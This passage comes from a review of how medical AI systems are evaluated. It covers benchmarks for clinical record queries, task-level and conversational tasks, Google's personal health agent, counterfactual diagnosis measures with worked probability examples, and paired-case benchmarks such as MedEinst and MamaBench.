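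Population questions did not need longer queries either. Qiao and colleagues counted the parts of each reference query, such as joins, conditions and nested selections, and found an average of 30.7 for population questions and 33.5 for single-patient questions. The important difference is how many patients a mistake can affect. A rule that is wrong for one patient in a hundred will usually give the right answer about a single patient. Applied to a thousand patients, it will misclassify about ten, and the total will probably be wrong. Some of the gap therefore arises because a question about one patient often doesn't expose a faulty rule.

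In one example, 250 patients had a diagnosis of diverticulosis (small pouches in the bowel wall) and a kidney function test during their first hospital admission, and a microbiology test during their second. The model counted 771 because it looked for each patient's first admission with that diagnosis and test, even if it was their third or fourth admission overall.

Models made similar errors with diagnosis codes. When a question specified one asthma code, a model included all asthma codes and also matched any drug name containing "acetaminophen", which raised the count from 15 to 33. A doctor interested in asthma generally might have preferred the wider set of codes. On a question about ileus (a stalled bowel), a model included too few codes. Its search found both older and newer codes, but it kept only some of the newer ones and missed most of the relevant patients.

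Qiao and colleagues sorted 3,814 failed attempts by type of error, with Gemini 2.5 Pro assigning most of the labels. The most common error was misunderstanding the request for Kimi-K2.5 (38%) and faulty query logic for GPT-4.1 (41%). Failing to find the right medical code came second for both, at 29% and 32%. Results also varied between runs. On a sample of 783 questions, Kimi-K2.5 answered 61% correctly in a single run, but only 50% correctly in all four runs.

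Faulty questions account for few of these failures. Four configurations of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all failed on 954 of the 3,915 questions, and annotators who reviewed 500 of these judged 95% valid. Exact matching can still be harsh. In a question about the five most common drugs, a model lost the point for listing atorvastatin fifth because the reference had docusate sodium, which was tied with it, though the model had also left out the required counts.

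### Tasks that end in an order

Once doctors have an answer, they often prescribe a drug, order a test or refer the patient. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reviews the chart and writes back. The model works in a test copy of a record system that contains altered records of real patients. It can search the records through FHIR, create prescriptions, orders for tests, referrals and messages, and save a note. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks.

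Liu and colleagues divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints. A program checks whether the right orders exist in the system afterwards, and a judge model grades most of the reasoning and the notes. A model completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. These are the results for six of the 12 models:

| Model | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed in all three attempts | Average tool calls per task |
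|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 46.3% | 28.0% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 31.7% | 18.0% | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 27.7% | 13.0% | 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | 23.0% | 9.0% | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 18.7% | 6.0% | 35.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.0% | 3.0% | 30.4 |

Requiring a model to pass every checkpoint makes its task score lower than its accuracy on individual steps. Each task has six or seven checkpoints. If they were all equally hard and independent of one another, a model that passed 89% of them would complete about 46% of the tasks. The strict standard still makes sense for unsupervised work, because a prescription for the right drug at the wrong dose can harm the patient.

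Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly on PhysicianBench, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed almost four times as many tasks, but it scored higher than Sonnet on EHR-Complex (0.63 overall versus 0.36). The two tests ran the models in different software, which may explain part of the reversal. Still, for these two models, skill at writing queries was a poor predictor of how well they handled a whole clinical task.

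Liu and colleagues sorted the failed checkpoints into four categories. Averaged over the 12 models, 12.4% of failures were in data retrieval (finding the necessary entries), 50.4% in clinical reasoning (interpreting them and choosing a course of action), 18.8% in action execution (creating the right orders) and 18.4% in documentation (writing a complete and safe note). They conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck, but the percentages alone can't establish this, because a benchmark with more reasoning checkpoints will record more reasoning failures even if every stage is equally hard.

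In their closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, neither model often reached an outright wrong conclusion. Most reasoning failures were incomplete answers that, for example, lacked a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. In most action failures, the model wrote the correct order in its note but never placed it. GPT-5.5 searched the record more on the tasks where it did better, and it was more likely to report the actual values. Opus 4.6 sometimes contradicted the chart, for instance by saying a patient was not taking a type of stomach-acid drug that was on the medication list.

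One run by Claude Opus 4.6 contained all four kinds of failure. The model, in the role of an endocrinologist, had to assess the treatment of a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of hormones from the adrenal glands. She had reported fatigue and unstable blood pressure. In the primary form, Addison's disease, the glands themselves fail and usually produce too little cortisol and aldosterone. In the secondary form, the glands lack a signal from the pituitary, so cortisol falls but aldosterone stays about normal. The patient had the secondary form, which her doctors attributed to long use of steroid eye drops and to opioids.

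The model retrieved the patient's diagnoses, drugs and test results, including the code for adrenal insufficiency of unspecified type, but did not use the code in its written plan. It diagnosed Addison's disease based on her high level of renin, a hormone that helps control blood pressure. It recommended fludrocortisone, a substitute for aldosterone, which she did not need and which can cause high blood pressure, low potassium and fluid overload. The plan also included an urgent cardiology referral that the model never created in the record system. The final note repeated the wrong diagnosis.

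Using the code would not have settled the question, because it covers both forms. But the model had also retrieved an aldosterone level of 37 ng/dL, which is not low. This was a discriminating finding, one that favours one candidate diagnosis over another, and it counted against Addison's disease. The patient was also taking valsartan, a blood pressure drug that can raise renin, and the steroid eye drops were on her medication list. The missing referral is a simpler failure but in some ways more worrying, because a doctor who read the plan would assume that cardiology had the request.

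### Requests in a doctor's shorthand

PhysicianBench gives the model a full written brief, whereas a busy doctor is more likely to ask a string of short questions. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of exchange with PhysAssistBench, which has 324 sessions of four requests each, built from MIMIC-IV records. The first request is always a lookup. Later ones may require the model to gather data from several sources, recommend a course of action or place an order, and the doctor leaves some details unstated. A request might be as short as "And the creatinine?", or begin with "given all this" and leave the model to work out which earlier findings matter. The model can search the record through FHIR and question the patient, whose replies Du and colleagues generated in advance.

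A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored each response against a list of criteria. In English, the open model GLM-5 (2026) had the highest average, 69.4%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) with 68.3%. Models rarely did well on all four requests in a session. Opus 4.7 had the best result of the 14 models, meeting at least 60% of the criteria on every request in 23.5% of sessions. At a threshold of 75%, its share fell to 8.0%.

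In PhysAssistBench, the models averaged 82.6% on lookups, 76.1% on orders and other changes to the record, 54.9% on clinical reasoning and 47.5% on gathering data from several sources. Models did well on orders here but often forgot to place them in PhysicianBench. An order in PhysAssistBench is the doctor's request itself, while in PhysicianBench it is one step in a long task and easier to leave out.

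Shorthand in doctors' requests explains only a small part of the difficulty. Du and colleagues gave eight models the same requests with everything spelled out, keeping the patients, tools and reference answers unchanged. With shorthand, scores were 2.2 points lower when the doctor had left out the verb, 2.8 points when a pronoun stood for an earlier finding, and 5.3 points for phrases such as "given all this". By comparison, the gap between lookups and data gathering was about 35 points.

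The models also scored an average of 26.4 points lower on requests that involved interviewing the patient than on those that needed only the record. Du and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of drawing out information in natural conversation. But the patient's replies were fixed, so no model had to deal with a patient who changed the story or misunderstood a question. The models more likely scored lower because they didn't ask the right questions or didn't use the replies well. Data gathering, the weakest type of task, could include patient interviews, so its low scores probably overlap with the lower scores on interview requests.

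Gemini 3.1 Pro met the 60% threshold throughout a session about twice as often in Chinese (22.5%) as in English (11.1%). On 23% of the requests it handled well only in Chinese, it searched too little in English. Du and colleagues suspect that English training data contains more disclaimers about AI having no access to medical records, but did not test this.

### Google's personal health agent

Assistants for consumers often work with data that people collect themselves. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) describes a Google system with three specialised agents, one for data analysis, one for medical knowledge and one for health coaching. An orchestrator coordinates them, since many questions need more than one. The data agent runs on a general model such as Gemini and analyses measurements from wearable devices together with health data such as blood test results, according to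 Google Research's *The anatomy of a personal health agent*. Someone who asks whether exercise is improving their health might get an answer that combines months of activity data with blood test results.

Google's researchers first tested each agent on its own speciality, then had users and health experts assess the whole system in open-ended conversations that drew on several kinds of data. The evaluation covered ten benchmark tasks, used both automated and human grading, and took users and experts more than 1,100 hours.

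*Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, October 2026) describes a study of the agent in *Nature*. The agent did better than Gemini on personal health tasks, but 17% of its summaries had safety gaps. The comparison is evidence that the specialised agents helped, but it does not make the gaps acceptable, because a consumer may act on a summary that no clinician has checked. How much harm the gaps could do depends on what was missing, since omitting a reminder to book a routine check-up matters far less than omitting a warning about chest pain.

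## Counterfactual diagnosis as a causal question

In PhysicianBench, Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed Addison's disease from a high renin level in a woman whose blood pressure drug could have raised it. Checking that diagnosis means asking whether her renin would have been high even without the disease. Counterfactual diagnosis makes this kind of check systematic. Building a test of it is hard, partly because researchers use "counterfactual" to mean different things and partly because nobody can observe what would have happened.

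### Three uses of the word

In the causal use, a counterfactual question asks whether an outcome that occurred would still have occurred without one of its possible causes. For example, would this patient have chest pain if he did not have angina? *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on language models, defines counterfactual causality in much the same way and mentions reviewing past clinical decisions as an application.

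In the paired-case use, a researcher changes one finding in a written case and asks for the diagnosis again. For example, *MedEinst* (2026) replaces a past collapsed lung with a past blood clot and keeps the rest of the case the same. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models add or drop drug warnings when the patient's details change. These tests don't require working out what would have happened to the first patient, because the changed case in effect describes a second patient.

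In the argumentative use, a system assumes that a diagnosis or prediction is false and looks for evidence to support that position. *EHR-RAG* (Cao, Chen and Guo, 2026) predicts events from long coded records, such as whether a patient will receive a heart attack diagnosis within a year. It runs one search for evidence that the event will happen and another for evidence that it will not. A language model argues each side separately. The prompt for the "counterfactual" side includes the instruction "Assume the outcome is negative" and an instruction to ignore evidence to the contrary. The model then compares the two arguments and decides, choosing the negative answer in a tie.

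One of their cases is a 56-year-old woman who had just had surgery on a brain aneurysm. One search was for complications that would suggest a long stay, such as fluid on the brain, and a second was for signs of recovery, such as walking unaided. Four hours after she arrived from surgery, the system correctly predicted a stay of less than a week, and she went home the next day. GPT-5 (2025) without the second search predicted a week or more because of the risky operation and her diabetes and obesity.

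The two-sided search seems to help, but it is hard to tell how much. When Cao and colleagues removed it, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 46.8% on predicting the severity of anaemia and from 74.1% to 70.6% on predicting long stays. However, the final anaemia prompt also included advice on which way to lean when uncertain, and the prompt printed for the simpler methods did not. The long-stay task came without such advice, so its smaller drop is a better guide to the search's effect. The claim that the gains carry over to other language models is less well supported. The scores printed for Claude Opus 4.5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B are identical to two decimal places for all six methods, which is presumably a copying error.

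The three uses differ in where the reference answer comes from. For EHR-RAG, it comes from the later record, which contains the date the patient went home. In a paired case, the case writer decides the correct diagnosis. For the causal question, no later entry exists, and a writer can answer it only by making assumptions about causes.

### Why the likeliest disease can explain nothing

Diagnostic programs have traditionally ranked diseases by posterior probability, the chance that a patient has the disease given everything known about them. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, argue that this is the wrong criterion, because a patient can have a disease that has nothing to do with their symptoms. The preprint, *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), gives the example of an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue.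 Many such patients have emphysema, a lung disease, but a good doctor would suggest something like angina, pain from a poor blood supply to the heart. Emphysema is more common among people with these symptoms mainly because smoking contributes to both the disease and the symptoms, which statisticians call confounding.

Some invented numbers show how the two approaches diverge. Suppose that 70% of smokers like this one have emphysema, which does not cause chest pain, and that 10% have angina, which causes it with probability 0.8. Other causes produce chest pain with probability 0.05. Suppose also that emphysema is equally common among smokers with and without angina. Out of 1,000 such smokers, 126 would have chest pain, and their pain would come from these sources:

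| Source of the pain | Patients | If angina were absent |
|---|---|---|
| Angina only | 76 | The pain would be gone |
| Angina and another cause | 4 | The pain would remain |
| Another cause only | 46 | The pain would remain |

One of the 46 patients in the last row also has angina, but it did not cause the pain. So 81 of the 126 patients have angina, a probability of 0.64. The probability of emphysema stays at 0.70, because the pain is not evidence for or against it. A program that ranks diseases by probability therefore puts emphysema first, although curing it would not relieve anyone's pain. Removing angina would relieve the pain of 76 of the 126 patients, a probability of 0.60.

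Richens and colleagues set three conditions for a measure that ranks diseases as explanations. Consistency requires the score to be proportional to the probability that the patient has the disease. Causality requires a score of zero for a disease that cannot cause any of the patient's symptoms. Simplicity requires a higher score for a disease that explains more of the symptoms. Posterior probability meets only the first condition. It violates the second, for example, by giving emphysema a score of 0.70.

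### Expected disablement and expected sufficiency

The expected disablement of a disease is the number of the patient's symptoms that one would expect to disappear if someone removed the disease:

Disablement(D, e) = Σ |S₊ ∖ S′₊| × P(S′ | e, do(D = F))

D is the disease, and e is the evidence, meaning everything known about the patient. S₊ is the set of symptoms the patient has. S′ is one possible pattern of symptoms in the imagined situation without the disease, and S′₊ is the set of symptoms present in that pattern. |S₊ ∖ S′₊| is the number of symptoms the patient has but would lose in that pattern. P is the probability of the pattern, and Σ is the sum over all possible patterns.

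The expression do(D = F) sets the disease to false by intervention, which is different from learning that the patient does not have it. If a doctor learns that a smoker has no emphysema, she may suspect that he smoked less than he said and lower her estimate of the chance that he has angina. Removing his emphysema would not change how much he had smoked or his chance of having angina.

With a single symptom, the pain either disappears, which counts as one lost symptom, or stays, which counts as none. It disappears with probability 0.60, so angina's expected disablement is 0.60, while emphysema's is 0. With several symptoms, the score can exceed 1.

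Expected sufficiency is the number of symptoms that one would expect to persist if someone removed every other possible cause:

Sufficiency(D, e) = Σ |S′₊| × P(S′ | e, do(Pa(S₊) ∖ D = F))

Pa(S₊) is the set of "parents" of the present symptoms, meaning all their direct causes, including those the model does not name. The intervention removes all of these causes except D, and the formula counts the symptoms that remain. For angina, this gives 80 out of 126, or 0.63, because the four patients with two sources of pain now count too.

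The choice of measure matters more when two causes overlap. Suppose that either lisinopril or spironolactone alone would have pushed the invented patient's potassium above the limit. Applying the same measures to drugs gives each a disablement of 0, because stopping one would leave the other, and a sufficiency of 1. A doctor needs the disablement to judge whether stopping spironolactone alone would fix the problem, but the sufficiency is more useful for deciding which drugs the patient should avoid in future.

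To compute the scores for hundreds of diseases, Richens and colleagues used a noisy-OR model. In such a model, each disease that is present independently either produces the symptom or fails to, and one success is enough. The probability of failure is written λ, which is 0.2 for angina and chest pain. Both measures then reduce to one formula:

[Σ (−1)^|Z| × P(S₋ = 0, Z = 0, D = 1 | R) × τ(Z)] ÷ P(S± | R)

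R stands for the patient's risk factors, S₋ for the symptoms the patient does not have, and S± for all the symptom findings, present and absent. A 1 means present and a 0 means absent. Z runs through every subset of the patient's symptoms, including the empty one, and |Z| is the number of symptoms in Z. Only τ differs between the measures. For disablement, τ is the sum of 1 − 1/λ over the symptoms in Z, and for sufficiency it is the sum of 1 − λ over the patient's symptoms outside Z.

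In the smoker's case, the empty subset contributes nothing to disablement. The subset containing the pain contributes −1 × (0.10 × 0.2 × 0.95) × (1 − 1/0.2) = 0.076, and dividing by 0.126 gives 0.60 again. For emphysema, λ is 1, so τ is 0. Richens and colleagues point out in the preprint that if τ were always 1, the formula would return the ordinary probability of the disease. The same disease model can therefore produce either ranking.

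Both measures count every symptom equally. A mild infection that explains a cough, a sore throat and tiredness can outscore a heart condition that explains only chest pain, even if the heart condition is more urgent to rule out. The scores rank explanations, but a doctor also has to consider the harm of missing each diagnosis.

### The test against 44 doctors

Richens and colleagues tested the rankings on 1,671 short invented cases, each written by one doctor around a particular disease and checked by several others. Doctors and epidemiologists had set the numbers in the disease model using population data and expert estimates, independently of the cases. The probability ranking and the counterfactual rankings used the same model, so any difference in their results came from the ranking method.

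The two counterfactual measures gave almost identical results, so the detailed figures are for expected sufficiency. It placed the correct disease higher than the probability ranking did in 412 cases, lower in 31 and equally high in 1,228. The average position of the correct disease improved from 3.81 to 3.16, where 1 is the top of the list. The gains were larger for rare diseases:

| Frequency of the disease for the patient's age and sex | Cases | Average position, by probability | Average position, counterfactual | Cases ranked higher by the counterfactual method |
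|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 131 | 2.85 | 2.50 | 15.3% |
| Common | 413 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 19.4% |
| Uncommon | 546 | 3.72 | 3.01 | 24.7% |
| Rare | 353 | 4.35 | 3.72 | 29.2% |
| Very rare | 210 | 5.45 | 4.38 | 32.9% |
| Extremely rare | 18 | 4.22 | 3.56 | 27.8% |

A likely reason is that a rare disease starts well down a list ordered by probability, below common conditions that the patient may have but that do not explain the symptoms. The method raised accuracy for the top-ranked disease by only 2.5%, but lists of more than five diseases missed the correct one about 30% less often. This improvement is still useful for differential diagnosis, where doctors use the lower-ranked diseases to help decide which tests to order.

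In a second experiment, 44 doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of the cases and listed as many diseases as they wished, 2.58 on average. For each case, the program returned a list of the same length as the doctor's. The doctors' lists contained the correct disease 71.40% of the time, compared with 72.52% for the probability ranking and 77.26% for the counterfactual ranking. That put the probability ranking in the top 48% of the doctors and the counterfactual ranking in the top 25%. The doctors could also read free-text case notes that the program did not receive.

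The counterfactual ranking scored higher than 32 doctors, tied with one and scored lower than 11. (The article's text gives 12 for the last figure, which would make 45 doctors instead of 44.) Many of these differences could be due to chance, because each doctor saw a limited number of cases. At 95% confidence, the ranking did at least as well as 20 doctors, and four doctors did at least as well as the ranking.

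The study does not show which of the three conditions produced the gain, because both measures it compared with probability meet all three. It is unclear how much of the gain would come from just ranking diseases by probability and removing those that cause none of the symptoms. Each case was also built around one disease, which suits a method that favours single explanations, but older patients in particular often have several diseases at once.

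The article originally declared no competing interests. In March 2021, Richens, Lee and Johri disclosed in *Author Correction* (2021) that all three were employees of Babylon Health, a London company with a commercial interest in automated diagnosis. They also put online the data and code, which had previously been available only on request, and added the missing column for the 18 extremely rare cases. The main results did not change. Readers of the original version could not tell from its statement of interests that the company's own staff had run the comparison with doctors.

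### What the answer depends on

The method needs a causal model that doctors have reason to trust, because a single wrong number can change the ranking. Emphysema scored 0 only because the example assumes it never causes chest pain. If it caused pain with probability 0.2, its expected disablement would be 0.49 and angina's would fall to 0.26. The two would tie if that probability were about 0.11. Someone has to estimate such numbers for every link between hundreds of diseases and their symptoms, often from doctors' judgement.

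Even perfect data would not always be enough. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both did occur. For a single symptom, expected disablement is this number multiplied by the probability of the disease. They show that data on how often outcomes occur cannot in general fix its value, even without confounding, and can only set limits on it. Let P(y|x) be the chance of the outcome with the cause, P(y|x′) the chance of the outcome without it, and P(y′|x′) the chance of no outcome without it. If there is no confounding, the limits are:

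- Lower limit: [P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] ÷ P(y|x), or 0 if that is negative
- Upper limit: the smaller of P(y|x) and P(y′|x′), divided by P(y|x)

Suppose a very large randomised trial enrols patients like the invented woman, all of them already taking lisinopril. High potassium develops in 30% of those who add spironolactone and in 20% of those who do not. For a patient who took spironolactone and has high potassium, the probability that the drug caused it has a lower limit of (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ 0.30, or one third, and an upper limit of 1. The drug may have caused high potassium in 10 of every 100 patients who took it, while another 20 would have had it anyway. Or it may have caused high potassium in 30 and prevented it in 20 others. The trial results would be the same in either case, so enrolling more patients would not help to choose between these explanations.

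Given how spironolactone acts on the kidneys, it is unlikely to prevent high potassium in anyone. If we assume that a cause never prevents the outcome, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, the answer is exactly one third. Noisy-OR models have this assumption built in, because adding a disease in them can never remove a symptom. Medicine has exceptions, such as diabetic nerve damage, which can hide the pain of a heart attack.

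The smoker's case is less sensitive to this assumption. In the example, chest pain is rare without angina, so the limits for a patient who has both are 0.94 and 1. Angina's expected disablement would then lie between 0.60 and 0.64 whether or not the assumption holds, well above emphysema's 0.

Later work has extended the theory but has not removed the gap. In *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, Xie and Li (2026) show how incomplete knowledge of causes can narrow the limits, which helps in medicine because doctors usually know some of the links but not all. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves that a set of formulas gives the tightest limits possible from trial and observational data alone, for causes and outcomes with any finite number of values. Narrowing the limits further therefore requires assumptions or additional information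 about the patients.

The 44-doctor study checked whether a ranking built from the counterfactual probabilities put the case writer's disease near the top. A ranking can do that even when the probabilities are wrong, so the study did not check the probabilities themselves. A patient's record cannot confirm them either, because it contains only what happened. If the invented patient stopped spironolactone in August and her potassium fell, that would be good evidence that the drug had contributed. But her kidneys or her diet might also have changed since July, and there would still be no July test without the drug.

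### Marking a "would it have happened anyway" reply

Researchers can test language models on cases whose causal rules they have set themselves, so that they know the correct answer exactly. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) does this with synthetic data. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) compares the probability of necessity implied by a model's answers with the true value, and reports that direct questions made the three models it tested look more capable than they were. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) scores each case separately, because an average can hide mistakes. If one patient would have recovered without treatment and another would not, a model that mixes them up still gets the overall proportion right.

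Models used to do badly on such questions. In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 averaged 14.5% on probability-of-necessity questions across different prompts and scored 50.2% with the best prompt. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these scores don't show how well current assistants would do. Even a high score today would show only that a model can reason correctly from causal rules it is given, whereas an assistant reading a chart has to supply the rules from its own medical knowledge.

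For questions about real charts, a single yes-or-no reference answer is defensible only when the limits are narrow. Tian and Pearl's lower limit gives question writers a rough guide. If there is no confounding and a cause more than doubles the risk of an outcome, the outcome would probably not have occurred without that cause. Spironolactone in the invented trial raises the risk by only 50%, so neither "yes" nor "no" is a safe reference answer. A writer could still ask the question, but would have to record the assumptions behind the expected answer or accept a range of answers.

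A marking scheme can instead score the parts of a reply that a clinician can check. For the potassium question, these include the two dated values, the start date of each drug and the mention of lisinopril as another possible cause. A reply should lose marks for stating that her potassium would certainly have been normal, even if it gets every date right.

A cautious answer should not earn marks automatically. If the smoker is known to have angina, the chance that he would have had the pain without it is at most 6%, so "it is impossible to say" is a poor answer. When several doctors write the reference answers, the test should keep their individual estimates as well as the majority view, because a judge model that is given only the majority view would mark down a reply that agrees with a reasonable minority.

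## Paired cases in which one changed finding changes the diagnosis

Two nearly identical versions of a case form a counterfactual pair if changing one finding changes the diagnosis. These pairs are easier to mark than questions about what would have happened without the disease, because the case writer decides the correct diagnosis for each version.

### What a pair measures

A model may learn that sudden, sharp chest pain in a young smoker usually means a collapsed lung. It will then diagnose a typical case correctly whether or not it considers the other findings. A second version of the case, with one finding changed to point to a blood clot in the lung, helps show whether it does consider them. A model that diagnosed every original case correctly and repeated the same answer for every changed case would get half of the cases right, but it would never get both cases in a pair right.

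Researchers report three figures for such tests. Base accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model diagnoses the original case correctly, and robust accuracy is the share in which it diagnoses both cases correctly. The bias trap rate is the share of pairs in which the model misdiagnoses the changed case, counting only pairs whose original case it diagnosed correctly.

Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026), in *MamaBench*, tested models on 217 pairs about the health of mothers and children. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), with the full version of a retrieval method that they designed, produced these counts:

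| | Changed case right | Changed case wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case right | 107 | 60 | 167 |
| Original case wrong | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Total | 139 | 78 | 217 |

Base accuracy is 167/217, or 77.0%. Robust accuracy is 107/217, or 49.3%, and the bias trap rate is 60/167, or 35.9%.

Robust accuracy is almost always lower than base accuracy because it requires two correct answers. A model with an 80% chance of solving any case, independently of the others, would solve both cases in 64% of pairs and have a trap rate of 20%, even if it had no tendency to keep its original diagnosis. GPT-4o's results fit this pattern closely. It missed the changed case 36% of the time, whether or not it had solved the original. If it tended to keep its original diagnosis, one would expect more misses in the pairs whose original it had solved. That tendency could still exist but be offset, because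 a model familiar with a group of diseases is more likely to solve both cases. To find out, researchers have to look at which wrong answers the model gave.

### How MedEinst built its pairs

*MedEinst*, published in July 2026, is much larger, with 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. Its name comes from the Einstellung effect, the psychologists' term for sticking with a familiar solution when a different one fits better. The researchers built the pairs in four steps:

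1. They took simulated patients from an existing dataset, DDXPlus, and kept those for whom the data gave the correct diagnosis and its strongest rival almost the same probability, with a gap of less than 0.5%.
2. A language model turned each patient's coded features into a first-person account.
3. A language model found the phrase that best favoured the original diagnosis over the rival and replaced it with a finding typical of the rival. The rest of the account stayed the same.
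4. Three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged the changed case. The pair stayed in the test if at least two of them accepted the rival as its diagnosis.

Both cases in one pair describe a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, stabbing chest pain, breathlessness, a fast pulse and low oxygen, whose relative has had a collapsed lung. In the original, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the changed case, he has instead had a clot in a deep vein, and the correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lung. The researchers' baseline model diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

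Four physicians with more than eight years' experience then reviewed 1,500 of the pairs, or 27.9%. They answered seven yes-or-no questions about each pair, such as whether both cases were plausible and whether the edit was minimal. According to *MedEinst*, 96.1% of the pairs passed, and the physicians agreed well (Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to several raters, was 0.79). The pass rate is puzzling because a pair was supposed to count as valid only if it passed all seven questions. On one question, only 94.3% of pairs passed, so the overall pass rate can't be higher than that.

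### Two ways to count a trap

The 17 systems tested were ten general models, five medical models and two systems in which several AI agents work together. GPT-5 (2025) had the highest base accuracy, solving the original case in 54.30% of pairs. Of those 54.30 percentage points, 15.78 were pairs in which it also solved the changed case, 28.17 were pairs in which it repeated the original diagnosis for the changed case, and 10.35 were pairs in which it gave some other wrong diagnosis.

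MedEinst counts a trap only when the model repeats the original diagnosis, so GPT-5's trap rate is 28.17/54.30, or 51.9%. MamaBench counts any miss, and under that rule GPT-5's rate on MedEinst would be 38.52/54.30, or 70.9%. Adewuyi and colleagues took the name of the measure from MedEinst and define "diagnostic fixation" as a return to the original diagnosis, but their formula also counts other misses.

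Both rates can be calculated for any model in MedEinst from its published scores. The table gives them for seven models, all from 2025.

| Model | Base accuracy | Robust accuracy | Trap rate, repeats only | Trap rate, any miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% | 79.5% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% | 84.1% |
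| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% | 70.5% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 3.2% | 36.7% | 78.6% |

The researchers conclude that more capable models are more prone to the trap because they learn common patterns so well that they overlook contrary evidence. GPT-5's trap rate is nine points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which seems to support this, but the two models missed the changed cases equally often. Claude was more likely to name a third disease, which would be no better for the patient. Lingshu-7B has the lowest trap rate of the 17 models under MedEinst's rule, yet it solved only about one pair in 31. A trap rate should therefore be read alongside robust accuracy, and a comparison between benchmarks should use the same rule for both.

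### Whether the original labels are sound

MedEinst's first step kept only cases in which the source data could hardly separate two diagnoses, although the paper describes its original cases as typical presentations in which the probabilities favour the correct diagnosis. Two nearly equal probabilities can't both be much above one half, so a reader who agreed completely with the source data would expect to diagnose about half of the original cases correctly at best. GPT-5's accuracy of 54.3% is slightly higher, which is possible because the probabilities are only approximate. Low base accuracy on MedEinst may therefore be due to the ambiguity of the cases as much as to any weakness in the models.

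The labels in *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) come from a simulation. A program drew an age, a sex and a disease for each of about 1.3 million patients, then drew symptoms according to how common they are in that disease, most of them independently of one another. The label is the disease that the program drew, even if the symptoms fit another disease better. The probabilities come from a commercial telemedicine system, which ranked the possible diseases for each patient. Fansi Tchango and colleagues discarded patients whose simulated disease was missing from the system's list, but kept those whose disease ranked below another.

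They also changed how common the diseases are. Without this step, three common conditions would have made up more than half of the dataset, so they capped the highest rates at 100% and raised the lowest to 10%. This suits training a program on many diseases, but it penalises a model that relies on real frequencies. MedEinst reports high trap rates for pulmonary embolism, which shares symptoms with anxiety, and for early HIV infection, which shares symptoms with flu. In a clinic, a doctor who thought of flu before HIV would usually be right. A decisive changed finding should override that expectation, but many findings are not decisive.

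For example, a past clot makes pulmonary embolism much more likely in the 22-year-old, but it does not rule out a collapsed lung, because the patient smokes and has a family history of one. Most doctors would want a chest X-ray, and perhaps a CT scan, before choosing. Script concordance tests, in which the test-taker judges how far a new finding should shift confidence in a diagnosis, could give a model credit for moving pulmonary embolism up its list. MedEinst gives credit only if the model puts pulmonary embolism first.

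The physicians checked whether the diagnoses given were appropriate, and the three AI judges checked whether the new diagnosis was "plausible and likely". Both tasks are easier than choosing the diagnosis without seeing the answer, so the reviews do not show how well doctors would do on these pairs. MedEinst's comparison includes no doctors, and nobody knows whether experienced clinicians would solve 90% of the pairs or 30%. If they solved 30%, GPT-5's 15.8% would look much less alarming. The scores are better evidence about differences between models than about how often a model would miss a decisive finding in practice.

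### Pairs written by clinicians

MamaBench avoids the simulation. Three clinicians in obstetrics, gynaecology and paediatrics wrote all 434 cases in the words of a patient or parent, such as the mother of a ten-day-old baby who refuses to eat. They changed each original as little as they could to shift the diagnosis, for example by replacing a symptom or making it more severe, changing a risk factor or the timing, or adding another illness. The cases cover 371 diagnoses. Claude Opus 4.5 marked the answers and was told to be lenient about the names of diagnoses but strict about details that would change the treatment.

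The table gives seven of the eight set-ups that Adewuyi and colleagues tested. EA-RAG is their own retrieval method.

| Model | Base accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points | Trap rate (any miss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (2026) | 54.8% | 27.2% | 27.6 | 50.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 (early 2026) | 76.0% | 45.6% | 30.4 | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o (2024), ordinary retrieval | 77.4% | 46.5% | 30.9 | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o, EA-RAG | 77.0% | 49.3% | 27.7 | 35.9% |
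| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 77.4% | 57.6% | 19.8 | 25.6% |
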